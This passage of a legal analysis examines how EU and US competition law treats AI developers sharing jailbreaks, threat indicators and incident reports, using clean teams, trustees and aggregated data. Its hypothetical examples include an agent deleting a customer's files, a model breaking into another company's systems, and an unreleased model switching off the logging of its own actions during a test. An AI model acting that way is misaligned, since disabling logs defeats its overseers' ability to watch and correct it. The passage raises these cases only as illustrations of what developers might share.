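Paragraph 412 lists market characteristics that make collusion more likely. AI has some of them, since there are few leading developers and becoming one is expensive. It mostly lacks others, such as similar products and stable conditions, because AI models differ in many respects and a developer's position can change within months. Developers could still collude on something narrower, such as how much testing to do before a release.

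The European Commission considers frequent information exchanges riskier because they help firms monitor one another, so it suggests sharing less often as a safeguard. This is sensible for sales figures, but a quarterly report of live attacks would be nearly useless. Developers that need to share threat data within minutes have to reduce the risk in another way, mainly by limiting what each message contains.

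A comparison with the market without the exchange should, on the whole, favour sharing jailbreaks, because it improves the recipients' products by making their models harder to misuse. However, if every developer receives its rivals' discoveries immediately, each may have less to gain from looking for flaws itself and may spend less on testing. This seems unlikely to outweigh the benefit while attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, but an authority could investigate it as an effect on innovation.

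### What a recipient should do

The presumption that a recipient uses the information it receives also applies to informal contacts, and the European Commission gives chat messages, emails and phone calls as examples. For example, if engineers from several developers share a channel for urgent threats, one of them might write that a new jailbreak won't matter for long because a replacement model is coming out on the ninth. That message creates legal risk for every developer in the channel, because even those that only wanted information about the jailbreak are presumed to use the release date.

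The company can protect itself by publicly distancing itself from the disclosure. "Publicly" means openly towards the other participants, and the distancing is judged by how they understand the company's intentions. An engineer who silently deletes the message has therefore probably not done enough. Under paragraph 410, a participant in a meeting should immediately and expressly say that it can't discuss the subject and ask the others to change it. If they carry on, it should leave in a way that makes the reason obvious. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new horizontal Guidelines* (2023) advises firms to make sure that shared minutes, or at least their own notes, record the objection.

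Crowell & Moring's *When Talking Things Through Is the Problem, Not the Solution* (2024) gives similar advice and recommends that a firm distance itself whenever it is in doubt. That is harder during an attack than at a trade association meeting, because an engineer who leaves the call may miss information needed to stop the attack. It would be more practical to reject the release date in writing, tell the company's lawyers, and continue discussing the jailbreak only if the others stop discussing the date. Even if the recipient objects, the sender may still be liable if an authority can establish a concerted practice.

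A firm can also show that it never became aware of the information. In *Eturas* (2016), which concerned a message sent to travel agencies through a shared booking system, the Court accepted that a recipient could prove that it had not received the message, had not looked at the relevant section, or had looked only after some time. It is unclear how this would apply to a threat feed that software reads automatically. A developer might argue that no employee saw a stray comment about a release, but the argument would be weak if the same software passed the comment to the product team.

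### Six kinds of information

The table applies these rules to six things a developer might want to send to a rival. The results are only probable, because they can depend on the market and on what the recipient already knows.

| Item | What a rival learns about the developer | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's network address | Almost nothing | Usually not sensitive |
| A jailbreak prompt | A current weakness in its model | Usually low risk if sent without performance data |
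| A count of blocked accounts | Possibly its number of users and how strictly it enforces its rules | Depends on detail, frequency and other available data |
| An incident report on a released model | How an existing product failed, and perhaps how it will change | Facts about the failure are lower risk than planned changes |
| The same report on an unreleased model | The existence, abilities or likely timing of a future product | Usually sensitive |
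| A planned safeguard with its launch date | When and how its product will change | Sensitive, and possibly a restriction by object |

The network address is the easiest case. It closely resembles the counterfeiter's IP address in the Commission's example of social media platforms, and it reveals information about the developer only if it belongs to an identifiable customer. It may still be personal data, in which case the developer must also comply with data protection law.

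A jailbreak reveals more, because it shows that a safeguard can fail. A rival's sales team could use it to embarrass the sender. This might harm the sender, but it is not collusion, and the rival learns nothing about the sender's plans except that it will try to fix the flaw. If the model is already on sale, the rival could usually find the same weakness by testing it. The risk rises when the sender also shares how often the jailbreak succeeds against each layer of its defences, or when the jailbreak works only on a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

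The count of blocked accounts can be commercially sensitive, like the lending figures in *Banco BPN/BIC*, even though it names nobody and looks like the least sensitive item. If a developer reports that it blocked 40,000 accounts last month, and its rivals know from an earlier presentation that it blocks about one account in 500, they can estimate that it has 20 million accounts. Monthly figures would also let them estimate how fast it is growing, or notice that it has become more lenient. A single total for the whole industry would reveal much less, if enough developers contribute.

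An incident report usually needs editing before a developer shares it. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's files after misreading an instruction. The instruction and the sequence of events describe a product already on the market, much like the environmental data in the Commission's example. The customer's name, the cost of compensation, and a decision to withdraw the feature until spring are a different kind of information. A rival may be able to test its own agent for the same fault without them.

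The same report would be much more sensitive if the model had not yet been released. Although the incident is in the past, a rival may learn from it that the model exists, that it can operate a computer for hours without help, and that its launch will probably be delayed. Removing the model's name may not be enough when there are only a few developers and rivals can guess which one is about to release something. It would be safer to describe the fault without mentioning the model. For example, if a test environment had an open internet connection, the developer can warn others about the connection without revealing what the model was able to do with it.

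The planned safeguard comes closest to the Court's description of an unlawful exchange, because its launch date and specification show when and how a developer will change its conduct. A developer that plans to require identity checks for biology questions from 1 June worries that some customers will leave. If it tells its rivals about the plan, they can decide whether to introduce the same checks or wait and take those customers. Agreeing to introduce the checks together would go further and become a joint countermeasure.

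Sharing a date has a real security purpose in one situation. When a flaw affects several models, the developer that found it may want everyone to keep quiet about it until they have all installed a fix, which is difficult to arrange without saying when the fix will be ready. The developers can keep the exchange narrow by discussing only that flaw and giving only the date on which it will be safe to publish. They don't need to explain how each company will fix the flaw or what else it will release that day.

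## Aggregated data and historical data

A developer can share a revealing figure, such as its monthly count of blocked accounts, more safely by combining it with its rivals' figures or by waiting until it is out of date. The European Commission recognises both methods in the Horizontal Guidelines. Aggregated data combines several firms' figures so that nobody can readily tell which firm a figure came from. Historical data is too old to reveal what a firm is doing now, or will do next, in the market concerned.

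Sharing only aggregated or historical data suits sales statistics in an industry with many firms and prices that change slowly. It is less suited to AI incident and threat data, because there are only a few leading developers and an attack on one of them may be over within hours.

### Totals and the exception for tight oligopolies

If colluding firms can see each member's sales, they can identify one that has quietly cut its price and retaliate. With only an industry total, they can't tell which firm to punish. Under paragraph 391 of the Guidelines, an exchange of aggregated information is therefore less likely to restrict competition if it is sufficiently difficult to attribute the information to particular firms, or if the figures cover a range of different products. The European Commission also sees benefits when a trade association publishes aggregated sales, capacity or cost figures,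 because competitors and customers get a clearer picture of the sector and save the cost of collecting the data themselves.

The same paragraph makes an exception, very important for AI, where a relatively small number of firms hold a sufficiently large share of the market, as in a tight oligopoly (a market that a few large firms dominate). The reassurance does not apply to them. The European Commission gives the example of a very tight and stable oligopoly whose members pool price data. If the pooled data shows a price below a certain level, the members can tell that somebody has undercut the others, and they can all retaliate without learning who it was.

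An exchange among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum might fall within this exception, although the example fits them less well because the AI market isn't stable and they would be sharing counts of attacks rather than prices. The exception wouldn't make their exchange unlawful, but they couldn't rely on aggregation alone and would have to assess the likely effects.

Suppose developers A, B and C tell an independent body that they detected 50, 30 and 20 extraction campaigns (large-scale attempts to distil a model), respectively, last quarter. The body releases only the total of 100, but B later announces its own figure. A and C can then each work out the other's figure by subtracting their own and B's from the total.

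| Developer | Own figure | What it learns from the total | What it learns from B's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | B and C had 50 between them | C had 20 |
| B | 30 | A and C had 70 between them | Nothing |
| C | 20 | A and B had 80 between them | A had 50 |

B's announcement lets A and C work out each other's figures, and B may not notice. B could have an innocent reason for it, such as warning its customers. The risk is realistic, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all published accounts of distillation attempts in February 2026. The pool could forbid its members to publish their own figures, but that might create a new competition problem if customers want the information when they choose a model.

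A may be able to estimate the other figures even without the announcement. If public information suggests that B has 1.5 times as many users as C, and A assumes that attacks are roughly proportional to users, A will attribute 30 of the remaining 50 to B and 20 to C. A change of membership can also reveal a developer's figures. If C leaves and the next total is 80, everyone can guess what C had been reporting. These figures have some commercial value because they suggest how attractive a model is to copy and how good its developer is at detecting attacks.

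An average can be useful to rivals even if nobody can trace it to a firm, and adding more contributors wouldn't change that. Suppose the developers pool the hours they spend testing a model before release, and the average is 1,000. A developer that spent 1,500 learns that it could cut its testing by a third and still match the industry average. A count of attacks is safer to pool because it mostly reflects what outsiders did, which developers can't easily change by agreement. It is not completely safe, since the count also depends on how hard each developer looks for attacks.

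### Suppressed cells and added noise

Statisticians have two common ways of protecting contributors when a total is too revealing. One is suppression, which means leaving out any cell of a table that rests on too few contributors. Suppose the body breaks its 100 campaigns down by what the attackers were trying to copy:

- coding ability: 60
- general reasoning: 36
- image generation: 4

If only B sells an image model, the last figure is B's alone, so the body leaves it blank. But anyone can recover the 4 by subtracting 60 and 36 from 100, so the body must also hide a second cell or withhold the total. If it hides the reasoning figure, readers learn only that reasoning and images together came to 40. With three developers, hiding cells this way soon leaves very little to publish. A rule that every cell must have at least three contributors would remove any cell for which one developer had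 nothing to report.

The other method is to add noise, a random amount that makes the published figure slightly wrong. For example, the body might add a random whole number from -10 to 10 and publish 93 instead of 100. A, which knows the range of the noise, can tell that the true total is between 83 and 103. If B then announces its 30, A can tell only that C's figure is between 3 and 23.

Adding noise to a total gives some protection, but to hide a contributor properly, the noise has to be about as large as the contribution. In a pool of a hundred similar firms, that much noise would change the total by about 1%. In a pool of three where one firm supplies half the total, it could make the total useless. The body should also publish each figure only once. If it released the same quarter's total every week with new noise, its members could average the results and closely estimate the true total.

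Neither method helps with threat indicators, the technical traces that let others recognise an attack. Adding noise to a network address turns it into a different address, and a developer that blocks it may block an innocent customer.

### The former American safety zone

The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission created a "safety zone" for this kind of exchange in their 1996 policy statements on health care. For nearly three decades, the agencies would not normally challenge an exchange of information among competitors that met its conditions. According to Mintz's *Out With The Old* (2023), a third party had to manage the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and the published figures had to be anonymous and aggregated. At least five firms had to contribute, and none could supply more than 25% of the data.

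The pool of 50, 30 and 20 fails this test because it has too few contributors and two of them exceed 25%. A pool of 25, 22, 20, 18 and 15 passes if it also meets the other conditions. It is better protected because each member knows only the sum of the other four figures, and would need to learn three of them to work out the fourth by subtraction. But similar shares make guessing easier. If the largest contributor divides the remaining 75 by four, its guess of 18.75 is within four of every rival's true figure.

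The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them "overly permissive" on information sharing and saying that it would judge cases individually. The Federal Trade Commission voted 3–0 to withdraw them on 14 July, as Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ in Withdrawing Health Care Antitrust Guidance* (2023) reports.

Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's Antitrust Division, had explained the reasons in a speech the day before the announcement. Mintz's account of the speech includes several that bear on AI. Algorithms could now work out competitors' strategies from large amounts of supposedly old, aggregated data. In earlier cases, firms had been able to separate aggregated data back into its parts. Having many participants had not always prevented harm either, since courts had condemned exchanges with as many as 365. Firms had also applied the test to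 industries for which the agencies never intended it.

AI developers can't easily dismiss the point about algorithms, because they are better equipped than almost anyone to extract patterns from data. Mintz objects that the department did not acknowledge that many exchanges, perhaps most, are harmless or useful. That criticism seems fair. The test was crude, but firms that met it knew their legal position, and trade associations in many industries relied on it.

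The agencies have not yet replaced it. The general guidelines on cooperation that they withdrew in late 2024 also contained safety zones. DLA Piper (2026) describes an inquiry into possible new guidance that took comments until 24 April 2026, and the agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old test never applied to Article 101, so an EU lawyer can use it as a rough check on whether a pool hides its contributors, but not as a defence.

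### How old the data must be

Old information is safer to share because it is a poor guide to what a firm will do next and comes too late for colluding firms to catch a cheat and punish it promptly. The European Commission sets no fixed age. Under paragraph 394, whether data is historical depends on the market, including how often buyers and sellers negotiate and how old the data is that firms normally use for business decisions. For example, data can be historical if it is several times older than the industry's average pricing cycle. The average contract length can be used instead of the pricing cycle if it indicates how often firms renegotiate prices.

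In two cases from the 1990s, the European Commission treated data on individual firms as recent for a year and as historical after that. *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992) concerned tractor makers that shared detailed sales records, and *Wirtschaftsvereinigung Stahl* (1997) concerned a German steel association's exchange of data on its members' deliveries. The one-year line helps firms because it covers unaggregated data. But the Guidelines mention it only in a footnote about past cases, and the tractor and steel markets of the 1990s have little in common with the market for AI models.

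*Sony* (2019) shows that age alone does not make data safe to share. The case concerned suppliers of optical disc drives that competed in auctions held by large computer makers. The General Court found that, in those circumstances, past auction results were highly relevant to competitors, who could use them to monitor one another and prepare for future contracts. Past results remain useful when the same few suppliers meet again in the next auction. AI developers that bid repeatedly for the same government or business customers are in a similar position.

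To apply the test to AI, a developer first has to choose which interval to measure. Release dates and list prices are public, so it can calculate the average time between releases or between price changes, although it has to decide whether a minor update counts as a release. Discounts for large customers are harder to observe. "Several times" has no official definition, but three is about the lowest plausible reading. If, hypothetically, developers changed list prices every three months, released a major model every six months, and signed business customers for a year, the data would become historical after nine months measured by price changes, eighteen months by releases, or three years by contracts.

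How old data should be before competitors share it probably depends on what it could reveal. A count of blocked accounts might help a rival estimate current sales, so the pricing cycle seems a suitable guide. A record of how a model failed reveals more about the model's quality, so the release cycle is a better guide. Even then, a fixed number of months can be too short or too long. If a model fails a test in January and launches in December, a report of the failure still describes a future product in November, ten months later. If the developer instead replaces the model in March, the report may lose most of its commercial value well before the end of the year.

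Continued use in safety testing does not seem to stop data from becoming historical under this test. One could argue that it does, since developers may use old jailbreaks for years to test new models. But the Guidelines are concerned with data that firms use for commercial decisions, and a developer can test its model against an old jailbreak without learning anything about what the sender plans to sell.

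### RealPage and Agri Stats

In two recent American cases, one enforcer expressed these principles as numerical criteria. Both cases involved a company that collected data from competitors and gave them something in return.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in 2024, alleging that the recommendations used competing landlords' confidential data. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that under the proposed settlement, the software generally can't use confidential data from competing properties to recommend a rent. Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure* notes that the ban on making such data accessible in the product covers even aggregated or anonymised data, with narrow exceptions. The settlement would let RealPage train its models on confidential data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't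 come from a lease still in force.

The department based the age limit on typical lease lengths. Most leases last 12 months, and only about 7% are longer. Data that is at least 16 months old will therefore exclude almost every current lease, and the settlement treats it as meeting that condition. This resembles the Commission's method, but the result is more lenient. For a typical 12-month contract, "several times older" would suggest at least two or three years. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because landlords never see the training data. The settlement also bars RealPage's existing models from using a variable for any area smaller than a state.

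Agri Stats collected data on prices, costs and output from American chicken, pork and turkey processors and sent it back to them in detailed reports, which usually named and ranked the participants. Some data was less than a week old when the processors received it. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), a typical sales report showed a processor how its price for a product compared with the national average and how much more it could earn by charging that average.

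The department's economic expert found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that the reports showed to be low as to cut one that they showed to be high. The expert also estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7%, and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, after processors stopped taking part. These estimates come from one side of a lawsuit that never reached trial. They also don't separate the harm caused by the averages from the harm caused by the names, rankings and consulting advice that accompanied them. Still, they support the worry that companies can treat an average as a target. Processors apparently raised prices to match the average, and AI developers who see an average for safety testing might reduce their own effort to match it.

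The proposed settlement of May 2026 bans the sales reports. Agri Stats can continue to report other statistics if the data is at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days old if it reflects production decisions. A statistic that covers at least half of a segment's sales must combine data from at least three processors, with none supplying more than 70% of it. A subsidiary already sells reports to anyone who wants them, and any new price categories in those reports must combine data from at least five processors, with none supplying more than 50%. Agri Stats must also stop listing and ranking participants.

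The three pools below show how different the old and new limits on the number and size of contributors are.

| Contributors' figures | Former safety zone (at least five, none above 25%) | Agri Stats (at least three, none above 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 22, 20, 18, 15 | Pass | Pass |
| 50, 30, 20 | Fail | Pass |
| 70, 29, 1 | Fail | Pass |

The last pool is barely aggregated. The contributor with 29 can subtract its own figure to find that the other two had 71 combined. If it knows that one of them is tiny, it can work out the leader's figure almost exactly. Three developers that used the Agri Stats numbers as a template could meet them and still reveal a great deal to one another.

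There are other reasons not to treat the settlement as a template. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns against reading it as a revival of the safety zone, since the current heads of the agencies prefer to assess each case separately. The parties also negotiated the numbers, so no judge decided whether three processors and 45 days are enough to protect competition. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* notes that the court had refused to dismiss the case before trial only a month earlier, and that the trial had been due to start on 18 May.

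The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) criticizes the RealPage settlement, asking how limits on data will prevent coordination if the software can still recommend above-market rents. AI developers might face a similar problem if they trained a common safety filter on pooled jailbreaks. Models that used the same filter might refuse the same requests, however old the jailbreaks were. Sharing the jailbreaks but having each developer build its own filter would avoid that.

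The Justice Department treats both detail and recency as a matter of degree. It says information several months old may still reflect current conditions if firms renew contracts only every six months or every year. It also considers an exchange riskier when competitors trust the accuracy of the data, for instance because a third party audits it. Security teams, however, need reliable data. An unverified list of attacker addresses might worry an antitrust enforcer less, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which addresses to block.

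### Indicators that have to be fresh and specific

For threat indicators, the delay and loss of detail that reduce legal risk also remove most of the security benefit. An engineer who wants to stop an attack needs the address, account or wording that the attacker is using now. An aggregate figure, such as a total of 100 campaigns, gives the engineer nothing to block. A delay is nearly as bad, because an attacker can often change addresses within minutes and may abandon a jailbreak once it stops working. If developers held back every indicator for the 45 days in the Agri Stats settlement, they would mostly be sharing a record of attacks that had already succeeded or failed. After nine months, the lowest of the illustrative figures for AI, the indicators would mainly interest researchers.

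Developers can reply that they don't need either safeguard for a raw indicator, because it reveals almost nothing about their strategy. The European Commission gives them some support in paragraph 392 of the Guidelines, where it says that, depending on the circumstances, raw data may be less commercially sensitive than data already processed into meaningful information. This is particularly so if each firm processes the data by its own proprietary method.

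Threat indicators can fit that description well. If A sends B a suspicious network address, B will normally check it against its own traffic and decide for itself whether to block, watch or ignore it. A has not told B what to do or what A itself will do, so the two still act independently. According to the law firm Pillsbury, American enforcers have said that properly structured exchanges of technical cyber threat information are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

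But the remark about raw data is cautious, and it doesn't protect everything an engineer might call raw. A network address is low-risk because of what it contains, not because it is raw. A complete log of a distillation campaign is also raw data, but a rival AI company could quickly learn from it which of the developer's products the attacker paid for, how many requests the developer allowed per minute, and how long the developer took to notice the campaign.

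Even harmless indicators can become revealing in large numbers. Suppose A, B and C stop reporting totals and warn one another about each campaign as they find it, with the sender's name on every warning. By the end of the quarter, each company can count 50 warnings from A, 30 from B and 20 from C. They have rebuilt, in real time, the table that the independent body was supposed to hide. Without the names, each company would know only the total of 100 and its own contribution, the same information it would have from the aggregated total.

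An intermediary could remove names before forwarding the warnings, but with so few developers, the contents may still identify the sender. A warning might describe a jailbreak that refers to a feature only one model has, or arrive on the day one company's service fails. Anonymity also makes warnings less useful for security, because the recipient can't easily judge how reliable the sender is or ask a follow-up question.

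Secrecy may itself look suspicious. In the Justice Department's announcement of the Agri Stats settlement, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of its Antitrust Division, said it was a red flag when companies considered information "too sensitive to share with the broader market" but shared it with their closest competitors. A working jailbreak that developers share only with each other fits that description. Developers can reasonably answer that they are hiding it from attackers, whereas the meat processors hid their reports from their customers. That answer would not cover a developer that regularly told its rivals how often its safeguards fail but refused to tell its customers.

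Developers can reduce the conflict by separating information that a recipient needs to block an attack from information that only describes the sender. They could send the address or the jailbreak immediately, without figures or commentary, and hold the number of affected accounts for a later industry total. A long delay in sharing that number would do little harm, because recipients don't need it to stop an attack.

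Incident data is easier to delay, because learning that a test environment had an open internet connection may still help a developer six months later if it has never checked its own. Aggregation is less suitable, because serious incidents are rare and a total of one or two hides very little. If the pool reported a single case of a model breaking into another company's systems, and one developer had been in the news for that, the other members would know whose incident it was. The developer could still share an edited account of the fault, but it would have to edit the report itself or trust somebody else with the full version.

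## Clean teams and independent trustees

A developer that doesn't want to edit an incident report itself can give the full version to a reader who can't use it to compete. The European Commission suggests two kinds of reader in paragraph 407 of its Horizontal Guidelines. A clean team is a restricted group of people inside a firm who take no part in its commercial operations and must follow strict confidentiality rules. A trustee is an independent third party that provides services to the firm.

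Clean teams and independent trustees differ mainly in where the sensitive information goes. Suppose an unreleased model at developer A switched off the logging of its own actions during a test, and developer B could learn from the near miss. If B has a clean team, A's full report goes to B, where perhaps five people read it and tell their colleagues only what to check. If A and B use a trustee, the full report goes to the trustee, who sends B an edited version. A has to trust either some of its rival's employees or an outsider. Developers can also combine the two, with a trustee sending more detail to clean teams than to anyone else.

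Neither arrangement makes an unlawful exchange lawful. The European Commission presents them as ways to reduce risk. B has arguably received A's information even if only its clean team has read it. B could try to rebut the presumption that it used the information by showing that nobody who shapes its products saw it. The argument is sensible, but the Guidelines don't guarantee that it will succeed.

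### Altice and the origin of clean teams

Clean teams come from merger practice. A buyer needs confidential information to value the company it wants to buy, but the two may be competitors and will remain so if the deal collapses. The Guidelines' definition of a clean team cites a merger case, the European Commission's *Case M.7993* (2018).

In December 2014 Altice, a multinational telecoms group, agreed to buy PT Portugal for €7.4 billion. Altice already owned two Portuguese operators that competed with it, and EU merger law barred Altice from taking control until the Commission approved the deal, which it did on 20 April 2015. In February and March 2015, Altice's executives visited PT Portugal three times and received recent margins, network costs and plans for keeping business customers. No clean team or confidentiality agreement covered these exchanges. PT Portugal's finance chief advised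 against holding meetings with many people while approval was pending, and Altice's head of business sales wrote to a colleague that the emails seemed premature. The Commission fined Altice €124.5 million for taking control too early and treated the exchanges as part of the infringement.

Altice argued that clean teams are hard to use in practice because a buyer can't properly value a company from aggregated and anonymous data. It also said that its executive management of only ten people was in effect the clean team, and that the managers of its Portuguese subsidiaries had seen none of the information. The European Commission rejected this argument because nobody had signed a confidentiality agreement and because Altice's top managers had operational roles. A firm therefore can't treat the managers who run its business as a clean team after the fact.

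In November 2023, the Court of Justice upheld the finding of early implementation, citing the exchange of sensitive information among other conduct, according to LexBlog's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altice's Gun Jumping Violation* (2023). National Law Review's *EU General Court Clarifies Rules on Gun Jumping* notes that the lower court did not discuss the missing clean team. The case therefore shows what the Commission will reject, but it gives developers little help in designing a clean team that would pass. Eubelius' *Practices that M&A dealmakers should avoid* advises merging firms to use "sufficiently robust" clean-team arrangements, but that phrase doesn't settle what would pass either.

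Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* explains that the 2023 Guidelines extended the use of clean teams from mergers to any form of cooperation between competitors. A merging company usually needs a clean team only for the months until the deal closes or collapses, but AI developers may exchange threat and incident data for years. Each developer would have to keep several skilled people away from commercial work for much longer than a merging company does.

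Lawyers have criticised the restriction on commercial work most directly. In *The new Horizontal Guidelines*, the Brussels law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) welcomed the mention of clean teams but regretted that the guidance was not extensive. The firm called the bar on anyone involved in "commercial operations" overly broad, because almost any job in a company is arguably related to them. In its view, the real concern is staff who make strategic decisions, for example on prices or volumes. The Commission's wording has become stricter. In *Altice* it excluded only people involved in "day-to-day" commercial operation, but it dropped that qualifier in 2023.

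### Running a clean team

The Guidelines contain almost no operating rules, so developers would have to write their own. In the example of A's logging failure, B would start by naming the members of its clean team in writing and giving A the list, so that A could object to anyone about to join B's product group. B should look at pay and reporting lines as well as job titles. An engineer whose bonus depends on sales, or whose manager runs the product, is a poor choice even if their work is purely technical.

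Clean team members should sign a confidentiality undertaking before they read anything. The European Commission described this sequence in *Altice*, where it said that a clean team's purpose is to give information to a limited number of people on a need-to-know basis and in aggregated form. Developers would have to adapt the aggregation element, because an average of several incidents wouldn't explain how A's model switched off its logging.

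The team also needs its own storage, which the rest of B can't search. AI companies have to be especially careful, because an internal assistant that can read every company document might reveal A's launch plans to a product manager. B should keep the reports out of its assistants and its training data. B would find it difficult to blame the software for a leak, since the Commission's guidance on pricing treats an algorithm as under the firm's control, much like an employee.

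The most important rule limits what information may leave the clean team. B's clean team could tell its colleagues to store logs where an agent can't change them and to search old test records for gaps. It should not pass on A's name, the abilities of A's model, or the model's expected release date. Even an instruction can reveal too much. If the team suddenly asks for tests of agents that work alone for twenty hours, B's product staff may guess that a rival is about to sell such an agent.

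A competition lawyer can check each message before it leaves the clean team, but this is too slow during an attack. B could approve some categories in advance, such as an attacker's network address or the wording of a jailbreak, and let the team forward them immediately. Everything else would wait for the lawyer. The team should log who opened each report and what it forwarded, because B may need to prove years later that its product staff saw nothing else.

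A member who moves to a commercial job takes the information along, so the rules need a waiting period. A fixed number of months is easy to administer but may be too short. Suppose a member reads in March that A plans a release in September. A six-month wait would be enough if A kept to its plan, but if A postponed the release until December, the member could be setting B's launch date while still knowing about A's. A safer rule would require the member to wait for a minimum period and until A has released or cancelled every product the member read about. The log of what each person has read makes this rule possible.

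The waiting period works only while B employs the member. AI researchers often change employers, and California, where many developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The duty of confidentiality can continue after the member leaves, but B can't keep a former employee out of commercial work elsewhere.

### Which AI staff can join

Developers need a clean team only for sensitive reports, especially those about unreleased models and planned safeguards. The table is a cautious guide to who could read such reports.

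| Role at the receiving developer | Influence on the product | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who doesn't advise on products | Little or none | Yes |
| Analyst who investigates attackers | Little, unless the analyst also decides which customers to keep | Usually |
| Researcher who only tests finished models for dangerous abilities | Some, if the results can delay a release | Yes, if others decide on the release |
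| Safety researcher who also helps train the next product model | Direct | No |
| Head of product | Direct | No |

The hardest case is a safety researcher who also helps train the next product model. Suppose she spends three days a week studying failures and two days training B's next model to refuse dangerous requests. On a literal reading of the Guidelines, she is involved in commercial operations, because B will sell the model. She would have a stronger argument under Van Bael & Bellis's narrower test, since she doesn't set prices or decide how much computing capacity to offer.

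But firms compete on more than price. In *Altice*, the European Commission treated detailed technical information about PT Portugal's network as sensitive, partly because telecoms operators compete on network quality and coverage. AI developers also compete on what their models can do and how often they refuse. If the researcher reads that A's next model will refuse far fewer biology questions, she may relax B's model without consciously deciding to copy A. So she should not read reports about unreleased models or planned safeguards while she works on training.

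This is a drawback because people who train models are often the best at understanding why one failed. B could take her off training while she serves on the clean team and for the waiting period afterwards, but few developers will want to do that with many good researchers. It is easier for the clean team to ask her a general question, such as how an agent might interfere with its own logs, without showing her A's report. She can also use the team's edited lesson in training, as long as it doesn't reveal A's plans.

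A small developer may have nobody suitable for a clean team. In a company of twelve people, the founder might train the model, negotiate with customers and answer security alerts. That puts the company in a worse position than Altice, because the Commission objected to the roles of Altice's managers, not their number. The company could hire an outside engineer or law firm to read the reports, since the Commission's description in *Altice* allows a clean team to include advisers. If it can't afford that, it should accept only information that isn't commercially sensitive, including edited lessons from a trustee. It would lose some detail, but it could still send its own reports to the trustee.

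### What a trustee does

The law firm Steptoe says trustees are very common when companies have to cooperate on regulatory filings. The trustee collects each company's data under a non-disclosure agreement, checks it, and combines it into a dataset that the contributors can't separate back into individual companies' data. The European Commission's Guidelines give a similar example, in which a consultancy collects information on demand, stocks and capacity for essential medical products that often run short. The producers receive only aggregated results, and the project ends once shortages are no longer an urgent threat.

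A trustee for AI incidents would have a harder job, because it would have to rewrite individual reports instead of adding up numbers. It might reduce A's report to two sentences, saying that an agent with administrator rights disabled its own logging and that developers should check that agents can't write to log storage. The trustee needs engineers who can recognise that the administrator rights matter and the model's test scores don't. It should follow the same rules as a clean team on undertakings, storage and logs. Waiting periods may matter even more, since an engineer who leaves the trustee for one developer could know the secrets of all the others.

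### When the intermediary breaks the law

Article 101 still applies when competitors pass information through a third party. In this arrangement, called a hub-and-spoke exchange, the third party (the hub) may itself be liable, even if it sells nothing in the market concerned.

The best-known example is AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). Its ordinary services included collecting market data, presenting statistics and auditing the figures that companies reported, which is close to what a trustee does. It also organised meetings for producers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics, supplied them with sales data, offered to mediate when tensions arose and encouraged them to compromise. The producers were fixing prices and dividing up markets and customers. The Commission imposed two fines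 of €174,000 on AC-Treuhand.

AC-Treuhand argued that it had only provided services and had no business of its own to restrict. The Court of Justice rejected this and applied the same test as for other participants. The firm must have intended to contribute to the participants' common objectives, and it must have known of their unlawful conduct, or been able to foresee it and been prepared to take the risk. A trustee that helps developers block attacks does not meet this test merely by handling sensitive data, because the common objective is lawful. It would risk liability if it knew the developers were also using its meetings to agree on release dates.

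The *ICAP* case concerned how much a hub must know to be liable for a cartel. The Commission accused the broker ICAP of facilitating six cartels among banks to manipulate the yen version of Libor, a benchmark interest rate based on the banks' own submissions, and fined it €14.96 million. The General Court of the European Union (2017) summarised its ruling in *The EU General Court annuls in part the Commission's decision*. The court annulled the finding on a 2008 cartel between UBS and RBS because the Commission had not proved that ICAP knew of RBS's role or should have suspected it. It also annulled the fine because the Commission had not properly explained how it calculated the amount. The Commission's appeal failed in July 2019, as Competition Policy International's *EU: ICAP Wins Again in Fight Against Antitrust Fine* reports.

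ICAP's partial success offers trustees limited reassurance, because a single conversation was enough to prove its knowledge of an earlier cartel, in 2007, between the same two banks. A UBS trader had told an ICAP employee that both banks were going high on the six-month rate, and the General Court held that this alone showed ICAP knew of RBS's role. If a trustee's engineer received a similar message, saying that A and B had both agreed to hold back their next models until May, the trustee could hardly claim afterwards that it did not know of their agreement.

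*VM Remonts* (2016) dealt with the opposite problem, a client that may not know what its adviser is doing. According to Noerr's *European Court of Justice rules on liability for independent service providers* (2016), three Latvian companies bid to supply food to educational establishments, and one of them hired an outside adviser to help with its bid. The adviser also prepared the other two bids and set the prices about 5% apart. The Court of Justice had to decide whether the company was liable for what its adviser had done.

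The Court did not make clients automatically liable for independent contractors. Lexgo's *Court of Justice rules on companies' liability for anti-competitive practices* lists three situations in which a client is liable:

- The client actually controlled the contractor.
- The client knew of the anticompetitive aims and intended to contribute to them.
- The client could reasonably have foreseen the anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

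The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells criticises the third condition in particular. It is also awkward for AI developers. A developer that sends a report to a trustee expects the trustee to pass something on, so it can't claim that all disclosure was unforeseeable. It can only claim that it could not have foreseen the disclosure of a particular detail, which is much easier to argue if the trustee had clear written orders to withhold that detail. B is also at risk if it receives A's launch date from the trustee and doesn't object.

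### Three possible trustees

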